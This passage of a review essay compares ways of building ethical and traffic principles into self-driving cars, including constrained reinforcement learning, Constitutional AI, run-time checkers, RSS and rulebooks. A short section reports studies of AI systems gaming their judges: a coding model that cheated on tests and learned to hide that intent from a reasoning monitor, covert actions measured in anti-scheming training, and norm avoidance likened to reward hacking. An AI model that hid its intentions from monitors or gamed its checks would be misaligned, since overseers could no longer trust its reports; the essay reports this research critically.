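This method avoids choosing a value for $\lambda$, but engineers must still choose $\alpha$. In a small grid world, Varys and colleagues compared a route that avoids a lawn with shortcuts across it. The compliant route was worth 67 points for every value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the worst shortcut was worth 86, because the agent recovered its reputation before it reached the goal. With $\alpha = 5$, that shortcut was worth only 15, but a less serious one was still worth 75. The compliant route became the best one only when $\alpha$ fell to 1.2. Engineers can stop lowering $\alpha$ at that point, but they need to know beforehand which behaviour they want.

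The main experiment simulated a junction where the car had to give way to a vehicle with priority. The written norms covered the speed limit, priority and safe speeds. The social norms came from simulated drivers, who accelerated gently, stopped at the junction and occasionally exceeded the speed limit. These drivers took 21.7 to 22.5 seconds to cross. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the HAVA car averaged 22.5 seconds. A car with only the written norms took about 15 seconds, since it accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting. A car with only the social norms took about 16 seconds and drove through the junction without giving way.

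The last car failed by driving straight through the junction, where the drivers in its data had stopped. This must have lowered its reputation, but apparently it was still worthwhile. HAVA could not do the same because the simulator would have replaced the dangerous action, so much of its safety at the junction may come from this replacement rather than from what it learned from the reward.

Varys and colleagues count a policy as aligned if, wherever the two sets of norms are compatible, a statistical test cannot distinguish its driving from that of the simulated drivers. HAVA passed, with a p-value of 0.42. But the same drivers also supplied the training data for the social norms, and they followed the same traffic model that enforced safe speeds. The test therefore shows only that HAVA learned to match its examples. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that HAVA cannot distinguish antisocial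 driving from considerate driving if both are legal and both occur in the data. Squeezing past cyclists would often be an example of such antisocial driving.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, let the training algorithm find the weight. Their agent, EthicAR, tries to maximise its driving reward while keeping its expected ethical cost below a limit $\eta$:

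$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\, \big]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$, and $D(\pi)$ is its expected total ethical cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit $\eta$ and lowers it while the cost is below. People still have to choose $\eta$, but it is probably easier to discuss how much risk to allow than how many points of progress a unit of risk is worth.

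The cost is based on risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Harm is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the speeds, the masses and the angle between the two paths. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle, about 94% of the relative speed is assigned to her and 6% to the car, so her expected harm is much higher. The full cost combines the average risk to everyone, the differences between individuals' risks, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Li and Okhrin also trained a "selfish" version, which counts only the risk to the car itself.

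Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the ethical cost was almost always close to zero and gave the agent little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore had their algorithm return more often to moments where it had predicted the reward or the cost badly. They trained the agents in a simulator on 1,300 real scenarios that Waymo recorded, and tested them on 75 others. The table gives the average risks. EthicAR's stricter result comes from a cost limit of 0.6.

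| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |

In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The agent with no ethical cost tried to overtake and left her very little room, while EthicAR stayed behind her.

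The limit worked better than the penalty, but Li and Okhrin report only one penalty setting, and a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap. Even the selfish cost reduced the risk to others by three quarters, probably because a collision usually involves the car too. Li and Okhrin conclude that a car that considers other people is also safer itself than a selfish one. That was true at two of their three cost limits, but at the loosest, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself (0.025 against 0.031). The figures also vary a lot between scenarios, and the reported spread of the ethical version's risk to others (0.074) is larger than the average.

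The ordinary driving reward contains its own moral weights. It deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 15 for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. It therefore penalises driving off an empty road as heavily as hitting a pedestrian. The ethical cost partly corrects this, but someone who inspected only the part of the system labelled "ethical" would miss the weights in the driving reward.

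The test scenarios were new to EthicAR, but the risk formula was the same one used in training. If the formula underestimates the harm to a child, for example, the test will underestimate it too. Li and Okhrin also measured how many seconds remained before a collision if everyone kept moving as they were. EthicAR with the ethical cost had very few cases with both less than two seconds remaining and a high risk to others. This is useful evidence, although half of the criterion is the risk score used in training.

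### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models use the same mechanism with principles in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, the judge is a language model. A model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better satisfies a principle. These choices replace the human comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, although people's comparisons still taught the model to be helpful.

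Human raters found these models less harmful and less evasive than earlier ones trained on human feedback alone. The test was fairly independent because people had not supplied the training labels for harmlessness. But when training went on too long, some models became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to harmful requests. These reassurances presumably scored well with the reward model, although nobody had intended the principles to produce them.

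A written principle still needs interpretation. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases their writers did not foresee. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a court has to balance competing interests when rules and precedents don't settle a case. Caputo also notes that alignment researchers have borrowed from legal documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic used in the principles it published in 2023.

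Anthropic's newer constitution, published in January 2026, relies mainly on the model's judgement. It explains why Anthropic wants the model to behave in certain ways and keeps fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as helping someone make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic argues that fixed rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where judgement may be unreliable, or where people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. OpenAI's Model Spec makes a related distinction between rules that nobody can override and defaults that developers or users can change.

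Carmakers could similarly divide the work between rules and judgement. They might forbid a car to enter a junction on a red light unless an emergency vehicle is behind it, and leave how long it waits behind a cyclist to judgement. An evaluator could check the red-light rule with a short program, but would need another judge to assess the waiting, and that judge might interpret the principle differently from the judge used in training.

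### When the principle is no longer an independent test

A high score for following a principle is good evidence that a system follows it, provided the system wasn't trained on that principle. A system that was trained on it may have learned only to satisfy the principle's wording or the particular judge that applied it.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses the term "norm avoidance" for gaming the norms, and compares it to reward hacking. In some of its experiments, the agent itself creates the exception that exempts it from a norm. A car could do something similar if its rules allowed it to cross a double yellow line to pass a blocked lane. If the reward favoured speed, the car might learn to pull up behind parked trucks, because that would permit it to overtake the whole queue. A judge that checked only the wording of the rule would score this as fully compliant.

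A 2025 experiment at OpenAI shows that a system can learn to satisfy its judge without behaving well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its written reasoning and could often detect the cheating. When the researchers added the second model's verdict to the reward, the first model learned under strong training pressure to stop mentioning its intention to cheat. Its verdicts improved, but it still cheated at a significant rate. A driving policy may have no written reasoning to alter, but it could still drift towards manoeuvres that its judge scores too highly.

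Evaluators can respond by holding out a principle, that is, testing the system on a principle that was never part of the reward. For example, engineers could train a car on collision risk and test how much room it leaves for cyclists. This works best if the two principles are related but a car can satisfy one without satisfying the other. The test adds little if the principles are almost identical, and if they are unrelated, the car has had no chance to learn what the test requires. Holding out a principle also has a moral drawback, because people would usually prefer the car to have learned to follow it.

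A separate evaluator avoids this problem by checking the result with a different method, while the car still trains on the principle. Crash investigators could review EthicAR's riskiest manoeuvres without seeing its risk scores, and their verdicts would show whether low scores correspond to careful driving. A second standard of this kind exposed the overfitting in the Ethical Decision Head.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained language models to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. The tests covered a wide range of situations unlike those in training, so the principles did carry over. But the trained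 models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear outside a test.

Even an independent test loses some of its value each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, even though none was trained on the test.

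This complicates the earlier suggestion that engineers publish a principle before testing a car against it, because publication also lets them train on it. Evaluators can still publish the principle for criticism while keeping the test scenarios and scoring program secret. Once a company has seen its detailed results, the evaluators would need to write new scenarios for the next version.

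## Principles that check decisions while the car drives

A run-time check is a component that accepts or rejects each proposed action while the car is driving. It can stop a particular swerve in traffic, which neither training nor a test before release can do. Goodall's Phase 1 rules would have worked this way once his neural network was controlling the car. Several developers now apply rules to the output of a planner that learned from human driving, partly because they can add or change a rule without retraining the network.

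### From a proposal to a manoeuvre

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses the basic check in one formula:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} p_t & \text{if } p_t \in A \\ f_t & \text{if } p_t \notin A \end{cases}$$

Here $c_t$ is the command the car carries out at time $t$, $p_t$ is the planner's proposal, and $A$ is the set of admissible commands. If $p_t$ isn't in $A$, the car carries out the fallback $f_t$, which in this system means staying in the lane and slowing down. The car repeats the check at every decision step.

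Most of the work lies in determining which proposals are admissible. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a learned planner proposes 32 paths. The system first calculates how the car would actually drive each one, because the controller may not follow a path exactly. It then takes five measurements against a list of facts about the scene:

- how far the car's worst-placed corner stays inside the free width
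- how close the car comes to another road user who keeps moving at the listed velocity
- how far it drives in an oncoming lane
- how much space it leaves before the stop line at a red light
- how far its front bumper goes beyond the free stretch ahead

Each measurement has a limit. For example, the car may not cross the stop line at all, but its bumper may go up to 3 metres beyond the free stretch. The check removes every path that breaks a limit, and the planner chooses from the rest.

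Other systems correct the proposal. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, much as HAVA did during training, but leaves the trained network unchanged.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes in more detail what can follow a rejection. If none of the ordinary proposals passes, the system plans a recovery manoeuvre and checks that too. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes. During the manoeuvre, the system uses simpler checks to detect new hazards or a lack of progress, and can make the car brake or plan again. After the manoeuvre, the car returns to ordinary driving once an ordinary proposal passes.

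A run-time check doesn't have to involve an ethical principle. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a model's trajectory matches the manoeuvre described in the model's written reasoning. A car that planned to squeeze past a cyclist and then did so could pass this check.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known explicit rule set for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They began with the legal duty of care and specified what it requires on the road in five rules:

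1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Goodall's swerving car broke the second rule. The fifth doesn't excuse it, because the swerve caused another accident.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes, though other drivers can still hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prove mathematically that a car meets this aim, because they considered road testing hopeless as a way to show it. They estimated it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, and those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

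The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how the method works. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as $a_{\text{front}}$. The car behind takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and in the worst case accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ during that time. It then brakes at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until it stops. If the cars' speeds are $v_r$ (rear) and $v_f$ (front), the minimum safe distance is

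$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s²:

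$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

If the engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls from about 55 m to 37 m, and the safe distance falls to 22.0 m. The traffic is the same, but the car may now follow at little more than half the previous distance. If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², it will hit the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s (27 mph).

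The assumption about how hard the front car can brake matters just as much. If there were no limit, the last term would disappear and the safe distance would be about 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of assumptions as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Pessimistic assumptions cover more of what might happen but make the car so defensive that traffic cannot flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and says that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. Choosing a value for braking partly decides how much danger a car may impose on the people in front.

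When the distance becomes too short, the car must make a *proper response*. After the response time, it brakes at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of the lane, and extended the proof to working code. Neither proof can show that the assumptions about braking are true.

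RSS suits a hybrid design because a developer can apply its rules to any planner, including one that learned entirely from recordings.

### Human reasons as a trigger for replanning

A car that follows a cyclist slowly for ten minutes can satisfy every rule in RSS, even though this may suit nobody involved. In July 2025, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft University of Technology proposed a check for such situations in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*. They based it on meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. They represent three of these people, a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants to ride safely and comfortably, and the driver, who wants to arrive soon.

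Each person has a score between 0 and 1, which the system updates continuously. The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After $t$ seconds at that distance, it is

$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2(t - 10)}$$

The cyclist's score falls when the car is less than 8 metres away, and falls further once it has been that close for more than 5 seconds. The policymaker's score falls as the car moves across the centre line.

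If any score drops below 0.7, the system has the planner search for a new trajectory. The planner normally treats the oncoming lane almost like an obstacle, giving it a high penalty because traffic rules prohibit driving there. During replanning it can temporarily reduce that penalty, which may let it find a path around the cyclist.

Suryana and colleagues simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without supervision, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal, by which time the driver's score had fallen to zero. With supervision, the driver's score triggered replanning after 11.5 seconds. The car overtook and arrived after 18 seconds, and all three scores returned to 1. (By the published formula, the driver's score could not have been below 0.74 at 11.5 seconds, so the simulation must have differed slightly from the description.)

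This is one scenario, and its planner was a conventional search algorithm, not a learned one. Suryana and colleagues say the framework can assess trajectories from any planner, but they acknowledge that a threshold cannot be used to determine whether passing is safe with oncoming traffic or on a hilly road. The trigger only detects that somebody has a reason to object, and they also acknowledge that it doesn't resolve conflicts between people's reasons.

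The scores would not work as a veto. The team's mathematical formulation requires every score to stay above its threshold, but the cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres. On a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, no overtaking car could stay that far away. A strict check would therefore reject overtaking and eventually reject waiting too.

This supervisor can also lead the car to break a traffic rule, whereas most run-time checks exist to enforce rules. Suryana and colleagues cite some expert support for this from an interview study, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). The experts preferred the car to overtake gently and return promptly to its lane, and one said that overtaking would be acceptable if the opposite lane were empty. The supervisor does not score whether that lane is empty, so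 a separate safety check would have to enforce the condition. *CARE Drive* (2026) has since used the cyclist case to test whether such reasons influence the decisions of vision-language models, which interpret images and text.

### What developers disclose

*Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) describes how engineers at Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, encode the hard rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants" that must always hold. The system learns the rest from expert drivers. Many times a second, the software proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them and follows the best one, according to *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024). One requirement in the ranking is that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one, which is close to the fifth rule of RSS. Urmson also predicted that companies with purely end-to-end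 systems would end up adding code to the output, for instance to enforce stop signs.

More recent documents by other companies confirm that rule layers exist but give less detail about the rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that a learned model generates trajectories and that "a separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies them. It does not list the rules or thresholds, or explain what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory. Readers cannot tell from the document, for example, whether the layer includes a rule against illegal U-turns like the one police saw in San Bruno.

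*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes guardrails at General Motors that act directly on trajectories and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal argues that adding guardrails to a purely end-to-end model makes it safer but leaves it hard to validate, because engineers can't easily see how it reaches a decision. GM's design therefore also produces human-readable maps and tracks of other road users, which the guardrails can use. Agarwal doesn't say how large the safety margins are.

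Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says that RSS encodes core safety principles that "don't need to be learned". Mobileye has disclosed more than the others, since anyone can read the RSS formulas, but the post gives no values for the parameters. Depending on those values, a car might follow at 22 metres or at 40. Mobileye (2026) also reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification body, recommended Mobileye's safety management system for highly automated driving in March 2026. This outside scrutiny of how the company manages safety is useful, but other road users can't learn from it how closely the company's cars will follow them.

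NVIDIA uses a somewhat different arrangement in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system runs alongside a conventional safety system that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* mentions a "policy and safety evaluator" in NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA's page on its Halos safety programme describes the company's guardrails only in general terms.

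An evaluator would learn a lot from how often the rules overrule the planner, and why. If the rules rejected twice as many plans to run red lights after an update, the new planner would probably have learned worse behaviour, even if the rules had prevented every violation. Neither Waymo nor GM gives such a figure in these documents.

### Errors in perception

A checker can apply its rules only to what the car has detected. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, a trajectory that would hit her may pass every test. Bagnell makes the related point that engineers cannot enforce "don't depart the roadway" unless the system has a usable representation of the roadway. Similarly, the guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* works only with models that expose information about the scene.

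The proof behind RSS covers planning errors but not sensing errors. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing perception on large labelled datasets and using at least two independent systems to detect every object. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the systems fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two systems misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in a million. But if half of each system's misses happen in fog that causes both to fail, both miss about one pedestrian in 2,000.

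The same applies to the planner and its checker. In Waymo's design, one learned component generates the trajectories and also produces signals for validating them. The validation layer may have other sources of information, but an error in the learned component could affect both the trajectories and their validation. NVIDIA's parallel system should be less exposed to this problem because its sensing is also redundant. Developers can also monitor perception. *Drive the Thoughts* lists methods that detect when the input is unlike the training data, which a car could use to slow down before it relies on perception that may be wrong.

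### Choosing among the permitted options

A veto removes bad options but doesn't rank the rest. If it leaves 20 of 32 paths, the learned planner still chooses among them, and it may choose the one that passes a cyclist as closely as the rules allow. People may accept this if the limits are strict enough, since it leaves driving style to the learned planner. Otherwise, a principle must also help rank the remaining paths.

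The Delft team tried this in a companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025). After the 0.7 trigger, the system compares four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind the cyclist. It averages each person's score over the whole trajectory, then combines the three averages. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake ranked first and staying behind ranked last.

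This result is worrying for a method meant to protect the cyclist's interests. Averaging over time probably contributes to it, because a dangerously close pass lasts only a moment, while the penalty for waiting grows with every second. A rule based on the cyclist's worst moment would penalise the close pass more heavily.

Suryana and colleagues also multiply the total by a "balance" factor, which is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when someone has none. They intend it to prevent the system from ignoring anyone. But the factor depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it changes all four totals in the same proportion and cannot change which trajectory ranks first. Small changes to the weights themselves could abruptly change which trajectory ranks first, and Suryana and colleagues do not claim to know which weights are right.

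A minimum passing distance would be a simpler remedy. Engineers could program the car to reject any pass that leaves a cyclist less than 1.5 metres of space, for example, and let the planner rank the remaining options. This requires agreement on one number instead of a complete set of weights. When every available path breaks some rule, the minimum doesn't help, and the system also needs an order of priority among the rules.

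### When the fallback does harm

Most of these systems brake as a last resort, which can hurt people in the vehicle behind. This braking may also be exempt from the check that the car's other actions must pass. *Mosaic* (2026) verifies trajectories from both a learned planner and a rule-based one, but if both fail, the car makes an emergency stop that needs no verification. *AutoAgent0* states that its emergency braking lacks the assurance of a verified trajectory.

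Braking as a last resort is understandable, because a car with no acceptable option still has to do something. How hard it should brake is less obvious. *Mosaic* rejects 4.05 m/s², a limit for passengers' comfort, as too gentle for a last resort and uses stronger braking. From 20 m/s, a car needs about 49 metres to stop at 4.05 m/s² and 25 metres at 8 m/s². The shorter stop could save a pedestrian ahead, but it gives the driver behind less time to react.

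RSS has a partial answer. If the fallback never brakes harder than the safe distance allows for, every following driver who keeps that distance can stop in time. The rule also avoids contradictory demands, because the car obeys the lowest acceleration limit set by the cars ahead and never has to speed up for someone approaching from behind. But many people follow too closely. RSS holds the tailgating driver responsible for the resulting crash. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but passengers in a tailgating coach could still be injured, even though they did not choose the distance.

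It is better to avoid situations where emergency braking is the only option left. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* rejects a command if it is predicted to lead to a state that is unsafe or would prevent the car from completing its journey. A check like this could stop a car from driving onto a level crossing when the queue on the other side leaves no room for it. So far, the framework has used a rule-based planner, though its design also allows for a learned one.

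### Hesitant cars

Strict rules can make a car so cautious that it obstructs traffic and confuses other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car's actions must never affect anyone else. The car could then change lanes only if the gap were large enough not to disturb anyone, so in dense traffic it might never change lanes. They rejected this interpretation of the duty of care and required RSS to allow reasonably agile driving.

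A check need not make the car overcautious. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* raised task success by 15%, which would be unlikely if it merely made the car more cautious. One likely reason for the gain is that the guard intervenes only when a command is unsafe and then changes it as little as possible.

Even so, small error rates add up. A checker that examines ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe trajectory in 10,000, the car will brake or replan unnecessarily nearly four times an hour. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by loosening the limits, but the checker will then accept more dangerous trajectories. A developer who reports that a new version hesitates less should therefore report both kinds of error.

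## When the principles conflict

Even in everyday traffic, every option open to a car may break some rule. Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a two-way road with a solid centre line that continues for 2 km. The cyclist is doing 20 km/h, and the car would normally do 40. The lane is 3.5 metres wide. The car takes up 1.8 metres and the cyclist the 0.8 metres nearest the kerb. If the car passes within its lane, it can leave her at most 0.9 metres of space. To leave 1.5 metres, it has to cross the line by 0.6 metres. The oncoming lane looks empty.

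Safety counts heavily against passing within the lane. It also slightly favours staying behind over crossing the line, because an oncoming car might appear. The law favours staying behind too, since it forbids crossing the line and, in countries with a minimum passing distance, may also forbid passing within the lane. Courtesy is less clear, because a considerate driver would not hurry the cyclist, but following her for 2 km may make her nervous and holds up everyone behind. The passenger would save three minutes whichever way the car passed. Ross would have a person weigh such duties case by case, but a planner needs a method it can compute.

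### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a stated order of priority. Each rule $r$ gives a trajectory $x$ a number $r(x)$, which is 0 if the trajectory complies and grows with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the number could be how long the car exceeds it. For a collision with a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible.

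The order of priority can be partial. One rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave them unranked. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$ on a rule, it must do better on a more important one. If the rules form a single ranked list, the better trajectory is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule on which the two differ.

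Three rules are enough to show the conflict in the cyclist case. The clearance rule measures how far the gap falls short of 1.5 metres, the line rule measures how far the car crosses the line, and the delay rule measures lost time.

| Option | Clearance | Line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 180 s |
| Pass within the lane | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 |

Censi and colleagues tested two rulebooks on a car that had to get past a stationary vehicle. Both gave top priority to a rule against getting stuck, so the car always passed, but they ranked clearance and lane-keeping in opposite orders. The car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane-keeping did.

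A moving cyclist doesn't block the road, and in this case it doesn't matter whether the clearance rule or the line rule ranks higher. As long as both rank above delay, the car stays behind the cyclist, however long the road is. The car will cross the line only if delay ranks above the line rule, but then it will also cross to save a single second. If the designers put clearance first and leave the other two rules unranked, the rulebook rejects squeezing past but doesn't choose between staying behind and crossing the line. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful freedom for developers, who fill them in before the car drives. Here, that leaves developers to decide the question people disagree about, which is whether the car should cross the line to avoid delay.

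### Strict priority and weighted sums

The main alternative is a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds the results. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both describe weighted sums as the case where all rules rank equally, and strict priority as the case where the rules form a single ranked list.

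Wongpiromsarn's example shows a possible problem with strict priority. A car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom might step into the road. The car can remove any chance of hitting her either by braking hard to a stop or by keeping its speed and moving 1 metre out of its lane. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane-keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. Stopping scores 15 for disrupting traffic and 12.25 for discomfort, while moving over scores 1 for leaving the lane and nothing else. Under strict priority the car stops, because the two manoeuvres tie on collisions and the lane rule then decides. The car would still stop if it had to move only a centimetre out of its lane.

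If every weight is 1, the weighted sum is 27.25 for stopping and 1 for moving over, so the car moves over. But this adds metres to metres per second, and someone has to choose how much a metre counts relative to a metre per second.

Weights let the car respond to how much is at stake. Suppose that each metre across the line counts as much as 100 seconds of delay. Crossing by 0.6 metres then counts as much as 60 seconds, so the car overtakes the cyclist whenever staying behind her would delay it by more than a minute. Unfortunately, enough delay can also outweigh her safety. If each missing metre of clearance counts as much as 1,000 seconds, passing her within the lane, with 0.6 metres too little clearance, counts as much as 600. When oncoming traffic rules out the wide overtake, a delay of 11 minutes is enough to make the car squeeze past. If the sum includes everyone's time, a queue of 11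 people who each lose a minute has the same effect.

Wongpiromsarn addresses this by giving a rule a tolerance, below which violations count as zero. With a tolerance of 1 metre for lane-keeping, the car moves over instead of stopping. A tolerance can also produce sensible behaviour behind the cyclist. If engineers ranked clearance from the cyclist first, delay beyond 60 seconds second and staying within the line third, the car would wait on a short stretch, overtake widely on a long one, and never squeeze past while it could stay behind. People would still have to agree on the 60 seconds, and the car would have to predict the delay.

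Strict priority is more troubling when a high rule concerns blame. Censi and colleagues presented their planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car would have more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. The planner kept the car in its lane when collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, and the car hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

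That ranking would have stopped Goodall's car from pushing an innocent driver into oncoming traffic. But it also treats the mildest collision that is the car's fault as worse than the most severe one that isn't. A rule against endangering people outside the original conflict would address Goodall's case more directly than a rule against being at fault.

### Comparing a ranking with people's preferences

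For *ScenicRules*, a set of driving tests, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 rules, sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. They then compared the ranking with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The ranking matched 80.9% of the choices. Two models trained on such choices scored 79.1% and 82.3%, which is no clear difference given the margins of error. A typical rater agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

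A ranking that people wrote without the data predicted the choices about as well as models that had learned from them, which is encouraging for explicit principles but doesn't show that the choices were right. Chang and colleagues had to leave out progress and passenger comfort because of limits in the dataset. They argue that this did no harm because those rules rank lowest, but the cyclist case casts doubt on whether delay should always rank lowest.

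Agreement rose to about 86% when an algorithm reordered the groups for each scenario. The algorithm apparently chose the orders using the same preferences that Chang and colleagues then used to score them, so some improvement was inevitable. One change is still informative. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the original ranking favoured swerving away, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

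How a violation is measured can matter as much as the rule's rank. Chang and colleagues tried requiring only the car's centre, rather than the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road. This changed the preferred trajectory in 69 comparisons. In the cyclist example, the car's centre stays 0.3 metres inside its own lane during the wide overtake, so the overtake would not violate this version of the rule and the conflict would disappear.

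The team also used rulebooks as the standard for judging two simulated driving agents, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning, while an algorithm searched for situations where they failed. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the learned agent broke at least one rule in 96.9% of runs and the rule-based agent in 76.6%. Their average scores were much closer, at 0.134 and 0.127 on a scale where 1 means breaking every rule. Each score adds up the weights of the broken rules. With four rules in a single list, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others combined. But the score doesn't measure how badly a rule was broken, so a light scrape counts the same as a fatal crash.

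### When experts would break the rule

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (July 2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists about the cyclist case. Twelve were from universities and six from industry, and their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. The researchers had contacted 35 people, initially through their own professional networks. The paper reports seven countries, but its list of participants has only four: the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel.

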